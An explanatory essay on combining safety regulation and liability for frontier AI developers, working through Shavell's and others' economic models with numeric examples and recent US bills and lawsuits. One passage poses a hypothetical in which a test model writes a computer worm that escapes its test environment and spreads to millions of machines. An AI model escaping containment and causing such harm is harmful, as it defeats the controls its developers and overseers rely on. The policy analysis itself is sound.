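# Combining safety regulation and liability for frontier AI

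## Regulation, liability and approved risk levels

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models can harm people who never chose to deal with them, for instance by helping a criminal write a computer worm. Governments have two main ways to make these companies careful. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a developer must meet whether or not harm has occurred, such as required tests, safeguards or a limit on risk. A fire code that requires sprinklers in restaurants is regulation of this kind. Ex post liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Victims usually enforce it by suing, as a customer burned in a restaurant fire might sue the restaurant.

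Civil aviation, nuclear power and food production are all subject to both safety regulation and liability, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung noted in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). American lawmakers now propose both for AI. On the same day in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make suing AI developers easier and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks. Economists have compared regulation and liability since the 1970s, mostly with pollution, fires and car accidents in mind.

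### Why developers spend too little on safety

An example from Steven Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) illustrates the basic problem. A $2,000 sprinkler system would cut a restaurant's long-term risk of fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire would do $100,000 of harm. Sprinklers would therefore reduce expected harm from $4,000 to $1,000, a gain of $3,000, so the restaurant should install them. But if the owner would bear only half of the loss from a fire, the owner's gain would be $1,500, which is less than the system's price, and a sensible owner would not install it.

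A frontier developer that spends another month on testing loses revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. Economists call spending or effort that lowers the chance or size of harm *care*. If *x* is the amount of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that amount and *h* the harm, then socially optimal care is the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of precautions plus expected harm to everyone. A company that bears only a fraction *s* of the harm minimizes *x + s·p(x)h* instead, so it takes too little care.

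Care is distinct from the activity level, which is how much of the risky thing someone does. How fast a driver goes is a matter of care, and how many miles they drive is their activity level. For a developer, testing and safeguards are care, while the number of powerful models it trains and how widely it releases them make up its activity level.

Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out two basic forms of liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. This rule applies mostly to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a case in which researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The company would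 pay under negligence only if its containment fell short of reasonable care, but under strict liability it would pay even if nobody could reasonably have built better containment.

In the simplest setting, where courts make no mistakes and injurers can pay, strict liability and negligence both produce optimal care. Strict liability makes injurers bear the full social cost of their choices. Negligence produces the same care because meeting the court's standard costs injurers less than falling short and paying for accidents. The rules differ in how they affect the amount of an activity. A driver who meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that even careful driving causes, so each trip costs the driver less than it costs society, and people drive too much. Shavell's dictionary entry *liability for accidents* (2008) extends the point to anything that courts would struggle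 to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. This matters for AI because some of the best safeguards may not exist yet, and negligence gives developers too little incentive to invent them. Strict liability corrects this, but it risks discouraging models whose benefits, like their harms, go largely to other people.

### What it means to approve a risk level

An approved risk level is a probability and severity of harm that a government has set as tolerable or formally accepted from a developer. It differs from a fire code, which usually prescribes conduct. For example, a government might decide that a model may have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $1 billion of damage, and let the developer work out how to stay under that limit.

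In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed something similar to US lawmakers in a draft bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model's release if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. As reported, the bill puts numbers on the severity of harm but describes its probability only with the word "imminently". Senators had also discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would require care without setting a level of risk. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks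 and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. But a state that requires developers only to publish a safety framework, not to have it approved, has not accepted any particular level of risk.

Suppose a developer is exactly at the hypothetical level above, so expected harm is $1 million a year (one thousandth of $1 billion). A further safeguard costing $200,000 a year would halve the chance of the accident, reducing expected harm to other people by $500,000 a year. Under regulation alone, the developer has no regulatory reason to buy the safeguard because it already complies, though it might still buy it to protect its reputation or its own servers. If the developer had to pay for the accident in full, it would buy the safeguard, because doing so would save it $500,000 a year in expected damages.

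This is a defect only if the approved level is too lax for that developer. If the government had set the level at socially optimal care, any spending beyond it would be wasted. But to set it there, a regulator would need to know what each precaution costs and achieves at each company. The regulator would also have to keep revising the level as safety techniques improve, because the right level could become much too lax within a year.

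### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984), Shavell named four factors that determine whether regulation or liability better suits a risk: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they will be sued for it, and administrative cost.

Liability tends to require less knowledge from the government than regulation does. A regulator writing a safety rule must weigh the cost of precautions against their effect, whereas a court applying strict liability needs to establish only the harm and who caused it, and leaves the weighing to the company. Negligence loses part of this advantage because the court must also judge whether the company took enough care. Frontier developers will probably know far more about their models than any regulator. But the threat of damages influences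 only companies that believe their models might cause harm, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies that most underrate the danger will be the most eager to release models.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when whoever causes the harm can't pay for all of it. If the restaurant owner has only $10,000, a 4% chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $400, so the threat of a lawsuit won't persuade the owner to buy a $2,000 sprinkler system. An inspector can still get the owner to install one by threatening a fine. The frontier AI harms that most worry governments are those that would cost more than everything the developer owns.

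Injurers may also avoid being sued, because victims have to know that someone harmed them and then prove who did. People may never learn that they breathed an odorless carcinogen, or that a thief used a model to steal their bank login. Here too, regulation has an advantage, since an inspector can check a safeguard without tracing any injury to its source.

Shavell concluded that societies are broadly sensible in leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI looks more like those hazards than like a typical accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues say they would probably choose regulation if forced to pick one, but they think the choice is unnecessary.

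### Paying to check only after harm

Shavell returned to administrative cost in the sprinkler paper. Regulation and liability differ on this factor because a regulator checks compliance whether or not anything goes wrong, while a court examines a defendant's care only after someone has suffered harm.

Suppose it costs $500 for either an inspector or a court to find out whether a restaurant has sprinklers. If the regulator inspects every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. Under negligence, the threat of paying $100,000 is enough to get restaurants to install sprinklers, which lowers the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%. A court checks only after a fire, so the expected cost of checking is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant. This difference also affects which precautions are worth enforcing. Sprinklers yield a net gain of $1,000 per restaurant, so universal inspection is worthwhile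 only if a check costs less than $1,000, while negligence is worthwhile until a check costs $100,000.

Regulators could inspect restaurants at random, but enforcing a negligence rule would still be cheaper. With a $100,000 fine, a 2% chance of inspection makes the expected fine $2,000, just enough to persuade an owner to install sprinklers. Enforcement then costs $10 per restaurant, compared with $5 under negligence. Negligence costs less because carelessness raises an owner's chance of scrutiny, whereas random inspections are equally likely for careful and careless owners. An owner faces a court 4% of the time without sprinklers and 1% of the time with them. The 4% chance persuades owners to install sprinklers, so society pays for court cases only 1% of the time.

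The result does not depend on these numbers. Let a precaution cost *c* and lower the probability of harm *h* from *p₂* to *p₁*. With a fine equal to *h*, random inspections must occur with a probability of at least *c/h* to induce the precaution. The state can instead set the probability *q* of a suit after an accident so that a careless injurer faces a suit with the same probability, *qp₂ = c/h*. Injurers then take the precaution, so court inquiries occur with probability *qp₁*, which is less than *c/h*.

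Liability's cost advantage over well-run random inspection is the ratio *p₂/p₁*, which is four in the restaurant case. Shavell assumes that a court's inquiry costs the same as an inspector's, to keep the comparison clean. If the court's inquiry costs more than four times as much, the advantage in the restaurant case is gone. Shavell cites estimates that the administrative costs of litigation are a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. The saving is most secure where regulators would have to check everybody, or where accidents are rare and a precaution makes them much rarer.

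A stronger related argument is that courts can examine each case closely because they hear few. A fire code might not mention paper decorations hung too near a halogen lamp, and inspecting for every such hazard would cost too much, but a court would certainly consider the decorations after a fire. The equivalent at an AI company would be the many small decisions about access, monitoring and test conditions that no rulebook lists.

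### When the first harm could be a catastrophe

For the largest AI risks, the saving on inspections matters very little. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.4% to 0.1% would prevent $30 million of expected harm a year, a net gain of $20 million. If an audit to confirm that the safeguard is in place costs $1 million a year, regulation is clearly worth it, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit. A negligence rule would save nearly all of that $1 million if it worked. But a developer able to pay only $1 billion would have an expected liability of $4 million a year without the safeguard, so it would skip the safeguard, and society would lose the $20 million net gain to save $1 million on audits. Shavell's proof assumes that injurers can pay for the harm in full, and the paper notes that regulation may be superior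 when they fall far enough short.

Liability can help prevent catastrophes because the threat of paying damages operates from the start. In the restaurant example, it prevents most fires before any court hears a case. But the details of the law come late, because courts work out what reasonable care means case by case, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment.

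Harm short of a catastrophe can also trigger enforcement. Regulators already investigate after a crash or an oil spill, and Shavell observes that his argument covers any enforcement that begins with harm, whoever carries it out. A minor incident at an AI company could prompt close scrutiny of the same safeguards that are meant to prevent a major one. This works only to the extent that small failures precede large ones, which is not guaranteed for AI.

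So the cost argument supports liability mainly for ordinary harms and for precautions too numerous to regulate, and supports checking the few critical safeguards in advance. It does not settle what liability adds once a developer has passed those checks and the government has approved the remaining risk. Liability could put a price on that risk, as in the example of the $200,000 safeguard, but it might not increase safety investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model of companies that sell access to AI and the firms that build on it. In the model, liability for the AI provider raises safety investment directly but also cuts profits, which limits what everyone can invest. Either effect can be larger, and the provider may pass much of its liability on through higher access fees.

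## Why using both can do better than either alone

Regulators often know too little about each company's risks, and liability is a weak deterrent for companies that might not be sued or might be unable to pay damages. Shavell built an economic model around these two weaknesses in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983; published in a journal as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, 1984). Shavell found that regulation and liability together are generally better than either alone, and that a regulator should usually demand less care when companies also face liability.

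### What companies do under each arrangement

In the model, each extra dollar a company spends on care, *x*, lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, by less than the dollar before. Companies differ only in *h*, the harm an accident would do. Two warehouses might store the same chemicals, one in a desert and the other next to a school. Each company knows its own *h*, while the regulator knows only how *h* varies across companies.

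Socially optimal care still minimizes *x + p(x)h*, so a company should keep spending until another dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar (*−p′(x)h = 1*). This level of care, *X(h)*, rises with *h*, so the warehouse next to the school should spend more.

Suppose there is strict liability and no regulation. Victims sue with probability *q* after an accident, and the company has assets *y*. The company minimizes *x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)*, where min(*h, y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. This is society's problem with a smaller number in place of *h*, so the company takes care *X(q·min(h, y))*. A company that could do $100 million of harm, has $40 million and expects a suit half the time will act as if the harm were $20 million. Shavell calls this dilution of incentives. Companies that could do more harm still take more care, but only until the harm reaches the value of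 their assets, because their expected liability for an accident stops rising there.

According to Shavell, a negligence rule produces much the same pattern. The main difference is that companies take exactly the care the court requires if suits are likely enough and their assets are large enough.

Under regulation alone, every company must spend at least a standard *s*, and none has a reason to spend more. The regulator chooses *s* to minimize *s + p(s)E[h]*, where *E[h]* is average harm. The best standard, *X(E[h])*, suits a company of average danger, so safer companies spend too much and more dangerous ones too little. If a government could use only one instrument, regulation would be better when companies are very similar or when lawsuits are a weak threat, and liability would be better otherwise.

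When regulation and liability both apply, each company takes the care that the standard requires or the care that liability would induce, whichever is greater. The regulator then chooses the standard, *s*, knowing that some companies will exceed it.

### Why the standard should usually be lower

Without liability, if a regulator lowered the best standard for regulation alone by a dollar, every company would spend a dollar less on care. The savings at safer companies would just offset the extra expected harm from dangerous ones, because otherwise the standard would not have been the best one.

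With liability in place, the companies that exceed the standard for fear of lawsuits would not cut their precautions if the regulator lowered it. These are the most dangerous companies, so the other companies' savings now outweigh the extra harm, and the regulator should lower the standard. It should stop when *−p′(s)* times the average harm among the companies that liability does not push above the standard equals 1, which sets the standard for the average company in that group.

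The standard should still be higher than *X(a)*, where *a* is the harm of the safest company. Raising it slightly above that level would cost the safest company almost nothing and improve care at somewhat more dangerous companies that liability leaves too careless.

The best arrangement depends on how weak the threat of lawsuits is. If victims always sue and every company can pay in full, liability alone produces socially optimal care, and adding a standard could only cause waste. If the likelihood of suits or the companies' assets fall somewhat short of that, using both is best. If they fall far short, the threat of lawsuits would not lead any company to take more care than the standard requires. Liability then adds nothing, and the regulator should keep the standard it would use without liability.

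Liability can make a company do more than the standard that is best for regulation alone when the payment the company expects after an accident, *q·min(h, y)*, exceeds *E[h]*, the average harm for which the regulator set that standard. The regulator should lower the standard if any company meets this condition. A lower standard may still be better if none does, as in one of Shavell's examples.

### Shavell's numerical example

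In the example, the harm from a company's accident is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The probability of an accident is *p(x) = e^(−0.1x)*, so each additional $7 or so of care halves it. Socially optimal care is then *X(h) = 10 ln(0.1h)*, or $69.08 for the safest company and $92.10 for the most dangerous. Average harm is $55,000, so the best standard for regulation alone is $86.12.

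Shavell compares three combinations of assets and chances of being sued. The costs below are calculated from the formula and equal spending on care plus expected harm.

| Assets and chance of suit | Most care that liability alone induces | Best standard with liability | Companies the standard affects | Average cost, liability alone | Average cost, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $88.82 | $70 | Harm below about $13,000 | $94.73 | $94.73 |
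| $70,000 and 65% | $84.23 | $76 | Harm below about $31,000 | $96.17 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $80.06 | $86.12 | All | $99.44 | $96.12 |

Regulation alone costs $96.12 per company in every row, while socially optimal care at every company would cost $94.62. A perfect policy could therefore save $1.50 per company compared with regulation alone.

With $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of suit, adding liability to regulation achieves $1.39 of that saving. Liability alone does almost as well, and adding the $70 standard saves only about a tenth of a cent more. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit, using both saves 8 cents compared with regulation alone. Liability would not push any company past $86.12 here, but the regulator should still lower the standard to $76. Shavell ranks liability ahead of regulation in this case, but the formula gives nearly a tie, with regulation about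 5 cents cheaper. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of suit, liability contributes nothing.

Shavell proves that using both is best, but the gain over the best single instrument can be small. His model leaves out administrative costs, and in the $70,000 case a legal system that cost more than 8 cents per company would not be worth adding to regulation. The gain in this example is small partly because a single standard works fairly well. The most dangerous company could do ten times as much harm as the safest, but it should spend only a third more on care. Liability would add more where the right amount of care varies more between companies.

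### When the regulator knows something companies don't

Shavell also considered a regulator with knowledge of its own. In this case, part of the harm depends on the company's circumstances, which only the company knows. The rest is the same for all companies, and only the regulator knows it. For example, a health agency might have evidence that a chemical is more toxic than the industry believes. Shavell assumed that the regulator can't simply tell companies what it knows, because such evidence can be too complex or technical to convey.

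In the example, the company's own part is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $0 to $90,000, and the common part is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Companies have $80,000 and face a 90% chance of being sued. They don't know the common part, so they plan for something close to its average of $10,000.

If the common part is in fact $10,000, the best standard alongside liability is $70. If it is $20,000, companies underestimate the danger and the standard should rise to $81. If it is $0, fear of lawsuits already makes companies take more than enough care, so there should be no standard. Without liability, the best standard would rise only from $84.12 to $87.80 across this range. A regulator that can rely on liability should therefore adjust the standard much more in response to what it alone knows. But if the common danger were far greater than companies expected, no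 company would exceed the standard and regulation alone would be best.

The assumption that a regulator can't share what it knows may sometimes hold for AI. An intelligence agency could learn that a terrorist group is using models to plan an attack but be unable to reveal how it knows. A more common problem may be that developers hear the government's evidence and disagree with it.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this kind of disagreement. The developer in the model is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its AI might do, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic. Charging the developer for actual harm doesn't work, because an optimist expects to pay too little. A tax set in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so they would pretend to be less optimistic. In the model, the regulator can achieve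 the social optimum by first allowing release only to a test group, then using the results to decide whether to allow wider release.

In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reached a conclusion closer to Shavell's. They found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the optimum even when developers couldn't pay for all the harm. In the 2026 model, liability is unnecessary, largely because testing informs both the developer and the regulator, and the developer knows no more about harm than the regulator does. In Shavell's model, the main reason to keep liability is that the company knows more than the regulator. A key question for frontier AI is therefore how much developers know about their models' dangers that an approval process wouldn't reveal.

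### Larger damages and unequal wealth

A weakness of Shavell's result is that courts could correct for victims who don't sue. If victims sue only 90% of the time, courts could divide the harm by 0.9 when they set damages. *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) finds that if courts do this and all companies have the same wealth, using both instruments never beats using the better one alone.

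With damages of *h/q*, a company that can pay them expects to pay *h* per accident, so it takes socially optimal care. A company that can't pay them takes care *X(qy)*, as much as its assets justify. A standard below *X(qy)* would affect only companies that already take the right amount of care, and would make them take too much. A standard above *X(qy)* would set every company's level of care, so liability would have no effect.

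Among Shavell's companies with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, larger damages would lead every company that could cause up to $72,000 in harm to take socially optimal care. The $70 standard would then lead only companies that could cause less than about $11,000 in harm to spend too much.

Schmitz thinks it unsatisfactory to base a theory on courts that keep making the same mistake. But to avoid it, courts have to know how often injurers escape suit. For harms that are hard to trace to an AI model, that rate may be unknown, so courts may have no way to measure their error.

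Schmitz then showed that using both can be worthwhile even with correct damages, if some companies are richer than others. Suppose half the companies in Shavell's example have $10,000, half have $100,000, and victims always sue. Under liability alone, the rich companies spend the right amount on safety, but the poor ones spend only $69.08 however dangerous they are. The average cost is about $109, compared with $96.12 under regulation alone. With both, the best standard is about $84.60 and the average cost falls to about $95.80, because the standard raises what the poor companies spend and liability still makes the more dangerous rich companies spend more than the standard requires.

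The standard is again lower than under regulation alone, because the standard makes the safest rich companies overspend. Schmitz proved this for two levels of wealth, if poor companies are common enough. The chance of being sued can also differ between companies. *Safety regulation vs. liability with heterogeneous probabilities of suit* finds that regulation is better than liability if this chance varies enough and harm does not vary too much.

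### How a minimum standard can strengthen liability

In Shavell's and Schmitz's models, regulation controls some companies and liability controls others. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) explains that a regulatory standard can also make liability work better on the same company. This argument works best under negligence.

Shavell's formula also shows why a company with $30,000 that could do $100,000 of harm would choose to be negligent, even if victims always sue and the company knows that the court will require $92.10 of care. If it spends $92.10, it faces no liability. If it spends $80.06, it risks losing everything it owns, but that adds an expected loss of only $10, for a total cost of $90.06.

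Now a regulator requires at least $88 of care. A company that spends exactly $88 still has an expected loss of about $4.50, for a total of about $92.50, so it is cheaper to spend $92.10 and satisfy the court. The regulator gets the right amount of care while requiring less, and any requirement between about $87.20 and $92.10 would have the same effect. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci point out that a regulator therefore needs less information than it would without liability. It also doesn't have to enforce its rule perfectly, because the threat of a lawsuit also gives the company a reason to comply.

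A company that already meets the regulatory standard *s* will do more to satisfy a court only if the extra care costs less than *p(s)·q·y*, its expected payment if it stops at *s*. In the example, that payment is about $4.50. For a company with only $1,000, it would be about 15 cents, so the regulator would have to set its standard almost exactly right.

D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, found that regulation also helps liability when victims can reduce their own exposure and damages can't fully compensate them, as with death or serious injury. Negligence liability alone is inefficient in these cases. Adding safety regulation can let courts use a higher, more efficient standard of negligence, and the regulator should set its own standard below the courts'.

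An earlier paper, *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013), describes a related problem. In its example, the injurer could prevent a fatal accident by spending 20, and the victim could prevent it by spending 40, in an unspecified currency. If the accident happens, the injurer owes the victim's family 100. It would be cheapest for the injurer to take care, but the threat of paying damages may not ensure that it does. Money paid to the family doesn't compensate the person who dies, so the victim also has a strong reason to be careful. The injurer may therefore save its 20 because it expects the victim to spend 40, while the victim may do nothing because they expect the injurer to take care. If both are mistaken, neither takes care.

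D'Antoni and Tabbach use pedestrian crossings to illustrate this. Drivers are liable for hitting pedestrians in the United States, Canada, Italy and Israel. In parts of the US and Canada drivers usually stop, while in Italy and Israel pedestrians have to make sure the road is clear. Regulation can solve the problem by requiring the injurer to take care whatever the victim does. Full compensation would also solve it where possible, because victims would then have no reason to spend $40.

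Some AI harms fit this pattern. A hospital has a strong reason to protect its computers from malware written with AI, since no payment can bring back a patient who dies during an outage. A developer might rely on hospitals to protect themselves, even if the developer could block the malware more cheaply. The argument applies much less to an engineered pandemic, because most people can do little to protect themselves before it starts.

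### What changes with only a few developers

Shavell's regulator uses one standard because it can't assess each company separately. That limit is realistic for restaurants, but there are few enough frontier developers that a government could send experts to each one. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls for government institutions or neutral outside experts with the power to ensure that developers properly investigate and reduce the risks of their models. If these experts could work out each developer's *h*, the regulator could require socially optimal care from each one, and liability would then add no useful incentive in Shavell's model.

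A uniform standard is therefore unnecessary for frontier AI, but Shavell's argument for liability can hold even with a single developer. Suppose the regulator thinks this developer's harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. The regulator's calculation is the same as in Shavell's example, except that the range now describes uncertainty about one company instead of differences among many. Liability can still help if the developer knows better than the regulator where in the range its harm falls.

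Narrowing that range costs less when there are few companies, which favors regulation. With a 90% chance of suit, for example, liability would push a developer past the best standard for regulation alone only if its harm were at least 11% greater than the regulator's estimate. If inspectors could estimate harm that closely, adding liability would make little difference. They are unlikely to be that precise about a new AI model, because its worst uses may surprise even the people who built it. But such surprises don't favor liability either, because the developer has no private knowledge to act on.

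Separate standards matter more for Schmitz's argument. Schmitz notes that if the regulator could set standards according to wealth, it should regulate the poor companies and leave the rich ones to liability alone, so no company would need both. This might violate rules on equal treatment. A frontier developer that belongs to a company like Google can draw on far more money than a start-up can. But the same developer can be rich enough to pay for one harm, such as a bank's losses from fraud, and too poor to pay for another, such as a pandemic.

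By Schmitz's logic, liability would then cover the harms that developers can pay for, and regulation would cover the rest. That is a reasonable starting point, though many safeguards reduce both types of harm. For instance, protecting a model from theft makes it harder to use for either fraud or bioweapons, so a developer that improves its security for fear of ordinary lawsuits also lowers the risk of a catastrophe.

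In Shavell's model, liability probably adds little to preventing the catastrophe itself. If the regulator sets a standard for an average harm of $100 billion, fear of lawsuits will not make a developer with $20 billion take more care than the standard requires, however dangerous its model is. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua reach a similar conclusion about AI products such as self-driving cars. In their model, a well-designed liability rule can lead to the right amount of research on reducing general risks, but not on reducing extreme risks, where full liability is impractical. A later version of the paper adds that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better. Liability would have more effect if the regulator had set its standard too low, for example because the approved risk level was out of date.

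Shavell's model also assumes that the regulator knows exactly how care reduces the probability of an accident and is uncertain only about the size of the harm. This fits AI poorly, because the effect of safeguards is often harder to estimate than the size of the harm. Developers know more about their own models, so this uncertainty is a further argument for liability, at least where they can pay for the harm.

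The model also treats care as a single amount that the regulator can check, but a regulator can confirm that a developer ran a required test more easily than it can tell whether the staff tried hard to find problems. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci cite work by other economists in which regulation governs some precautions and liability governs those that are too costly for a regulator to observe. This division suits AI well, and it doesn't depend on how many developers there are.

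Another assumption is that spending on safety leaves a company's assets unchanged. Miceli and Segerson (2002) found in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that when care costs money, injurers with limited wealth may take either too much or too little of it. If an accident would bankrupt a company, any dollar it hadn't spent on safety would go to victims, so spending that dollar leaves the company worse off only if no accident happens. This hardly matters for rare disasters. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, it makes care only 0.1% cheaper for the company.

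A more serious problem is that the model treats each company's accidents as independent of what other companies do. If several AI models are equally capable, extra safeguards at one developer may only send a criminal to a competitor, so the harm depends mostly on the least careful developer. This favors a common minimum standard even where a regulator could write separate standards for different developers. It also reduces the benefit of using liability to push a few developers further, except when a developer's model can do something dangerous that no other available model can.

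## Uncertainty about what courts will demand

Shavell's argument for combining regulation and liability depends on companies escaping lawsuits or being unable to pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued for the combination without assuming either. Under negligence, a company has to guess how much care a court will require after an accident, and this uncertainty alone can lead it to take too much or too little. If it takes too little, a minimum safety standard can correct the problem.

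### How a company responds to an unknown standard

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) set out the model in an earlier version of the paper. Taking care *x* costs a company *C(x)*. Expected harm, *A(x)*, falls as care rises. After an accident, a court decides how much care the company should have taken, and the company pays for the harm only if it took less. *R(x)* is the company's estimate of the probability that the court will require more than *x*. The company therefore minimizes *C(x) + A(x)R(x)*.

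Extra care saves the company money in two ways. First, it reduces expected harm. The company counts that reduction only to the extent that it expects to be liable, so it saves *−A′(x)R(x)*. Kolstad and colleagues call this the injury effect. Second, extra care makes the court less likely to find the company negligent. This liability effect saves *A(x)q(x)*, where *q(x)* is the probability density of the court's standard at *x*.

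Society gains the whole reduction in harm, *−A′(x)*. The injury effect is smaller because the company ignores harm it doesn't expect to pay for, so this effect alone would produce too little care. The liability effect pushes toward too much care, because escaping a judgment saves the company money without benefiting society.

Liability gives a company little reason to take more care when it is very uncertain what a court will require. Another dollar spent on care barely changes its chance of meeting the standard, so it takes too little care. If the company knows the standard to within a few dollars, one more dollar could decide the case, so it adds a margin of safety and takes too much care. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of slight uncertainty. A company is also more likely to take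 too little care if further precautions are expensive or it expects courts to be lenient.

Shavell's formula from the previous section can show how large these effects are. A company that could do $100,000 of harm should spend $92.10 on care, which leaves $10 of expected harm. Suppose the company can pay for all the harm it does, victims always sue, and the company thinks the court's standard is equally likely to be anywhere within a certain distance of $92.10.

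| Furthest the standard might be from $92.10 | Company's spending on care | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $94.45 | $7.91 |
| $10 | $92.10 | $10.00 |
| $20 | $89.93 | $12.43 |
| $40 | $88.16 | $14.83 |

The differences in spending are small, but in the last row expected harm is almost 50% higher than it should be.

In a comment on the original article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) pointed out a gap in the proof. *A(x)* is an average over all the cases that might come to court, but the company pays only when the court requires more care than the company took. In the model, courts require more care when an activity turns out to be more dangerous, so the company pays in the worse cases and should expect to pay more than the average. Ewerhart and Schmitz repaired the proof by assuming both that courts award damages for the harm people would have expected beforehand instead of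 the actual harm, and that whatever makes the court's standard uncertain doesn't affect the probability of an accident.

They call these assumptions mild, but the assumptions fit AI badly. A court would normally award damages for what actually happened, and a disaster might convince the court that the model had needed more safeguards. The main result probably still holds, because a company would still ignore the cases in which it expects to escape liability. But those would be the less harmful cases, so care would fall short by less than the formula implies.

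Managers' attitudes to risk also affect how much a company spends on care. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a company considers only its average costs. In Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo's model (*Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?*), managers may dislike risk because bankruptcy would damage their own reputations and careers. Uncertainty about liability makes such managers spend more on care, sometimes too much, while managers who enjoy risk spend too little. People who bet billions of dollars on an unproven technology may enjoy risk more than most managers do.

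### How a minimum standard changes the guess

Suppose a regulator requires care of at least *s*. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the company then rules out any court standard below *s* but keeps the relative odds of the higher standards the same. The chance that a court will find the company negligent rises from *R(x)* to *R(x)/R(s)*, so the company takes more care.

In the last row of the table, a minimum of $82.10 would raise the company's spending from $88.16 to exactly the right amount, $92.10. The company was already spending more than the minimum, so it would have passed inspection without the increase. But it now knows that no court will accept less than $82.10, so the chance that a court would consider $88.16 too little rises from 55% to 88%.

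This is why the regulator should set its standard below socially optimal care. If the regulator required the full $92.10, the company would add a margin of safety and spend about $94. In Shavell's model, the standard should be lower because companies differ and liability controls the dangerous ones. Here it should be lower even if there is only one company and the regulator knows exactly how dangerous it is, so the argument also applies when a government can assess each frontier developer separately.

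A minimum standard does harm if the company is already too careful. In the $5 row, a minimum of $90.10 would raise spending from $94.45 to $96.37. To avoid this, the regulator needs to know whether care is too low or too high, which depends partly on what the company privately expects from courts.

Kolstad and colleagues concluded that courts can't announce a minimum themselves under the existing liability system. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made a similar point about AI in *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Courts can't announce rules before a case arrives, but legislation can set them in advance.

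### What approval would do to a developer's guess

Courts have barely begun to say what reasonable care means for frontier AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes the first large group of lawsuits, many of which allege that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. One, against Character Technologies, survived a motion to dismiss in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In another, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replies that its testing was thorough and that the model passed. There is no established rule for how much testing is enough. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product either. If it is, a partly stricter set of rules would apply.

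Whether this uncertainty is great enough to lead to too little care depends on how much harm is at stake. In the table, care fell short only when the standard might be more than $10 away, and $10 was also the expected harm that remained at optimal care. By the same arithmetic, a developer that can guess the court's standard only to within $400 million a year would take too little care if expected harm at optimal care were $50 million a year, but too much if it were $1 billion and the developer could pay for it.

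An approved risk level would change the developer's guess about what courts will demand, but not necessarily in the way Kolstad and colleagues assumed. The developer might instead expect courts to treat the government's approval as evidence that the developer had been careful enough. Kolstad and colleagues warned that their results depend on their assumption, and defended it by noting that no court at the time accepted regulatory compliance as a complete defense.

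In the $40 example, the company thinks before approval that there is a 37.5% chance that spending $82.10 would satisfy a court. Suppose the government then approves that level. If the company concludes that no court would accept less and that a court will probably want more, it spends $92.10. If approval raises the chance that $82.10 is enough to 50%, the company spends about $86.27, less than it would have spent without regulation. If the company becomes certain that $82.10 is enough, it spends that amount, and expected harm is nearly three times what it should be. So approval increases care only if it makes the company less confident that the approved level would satisfy a court.

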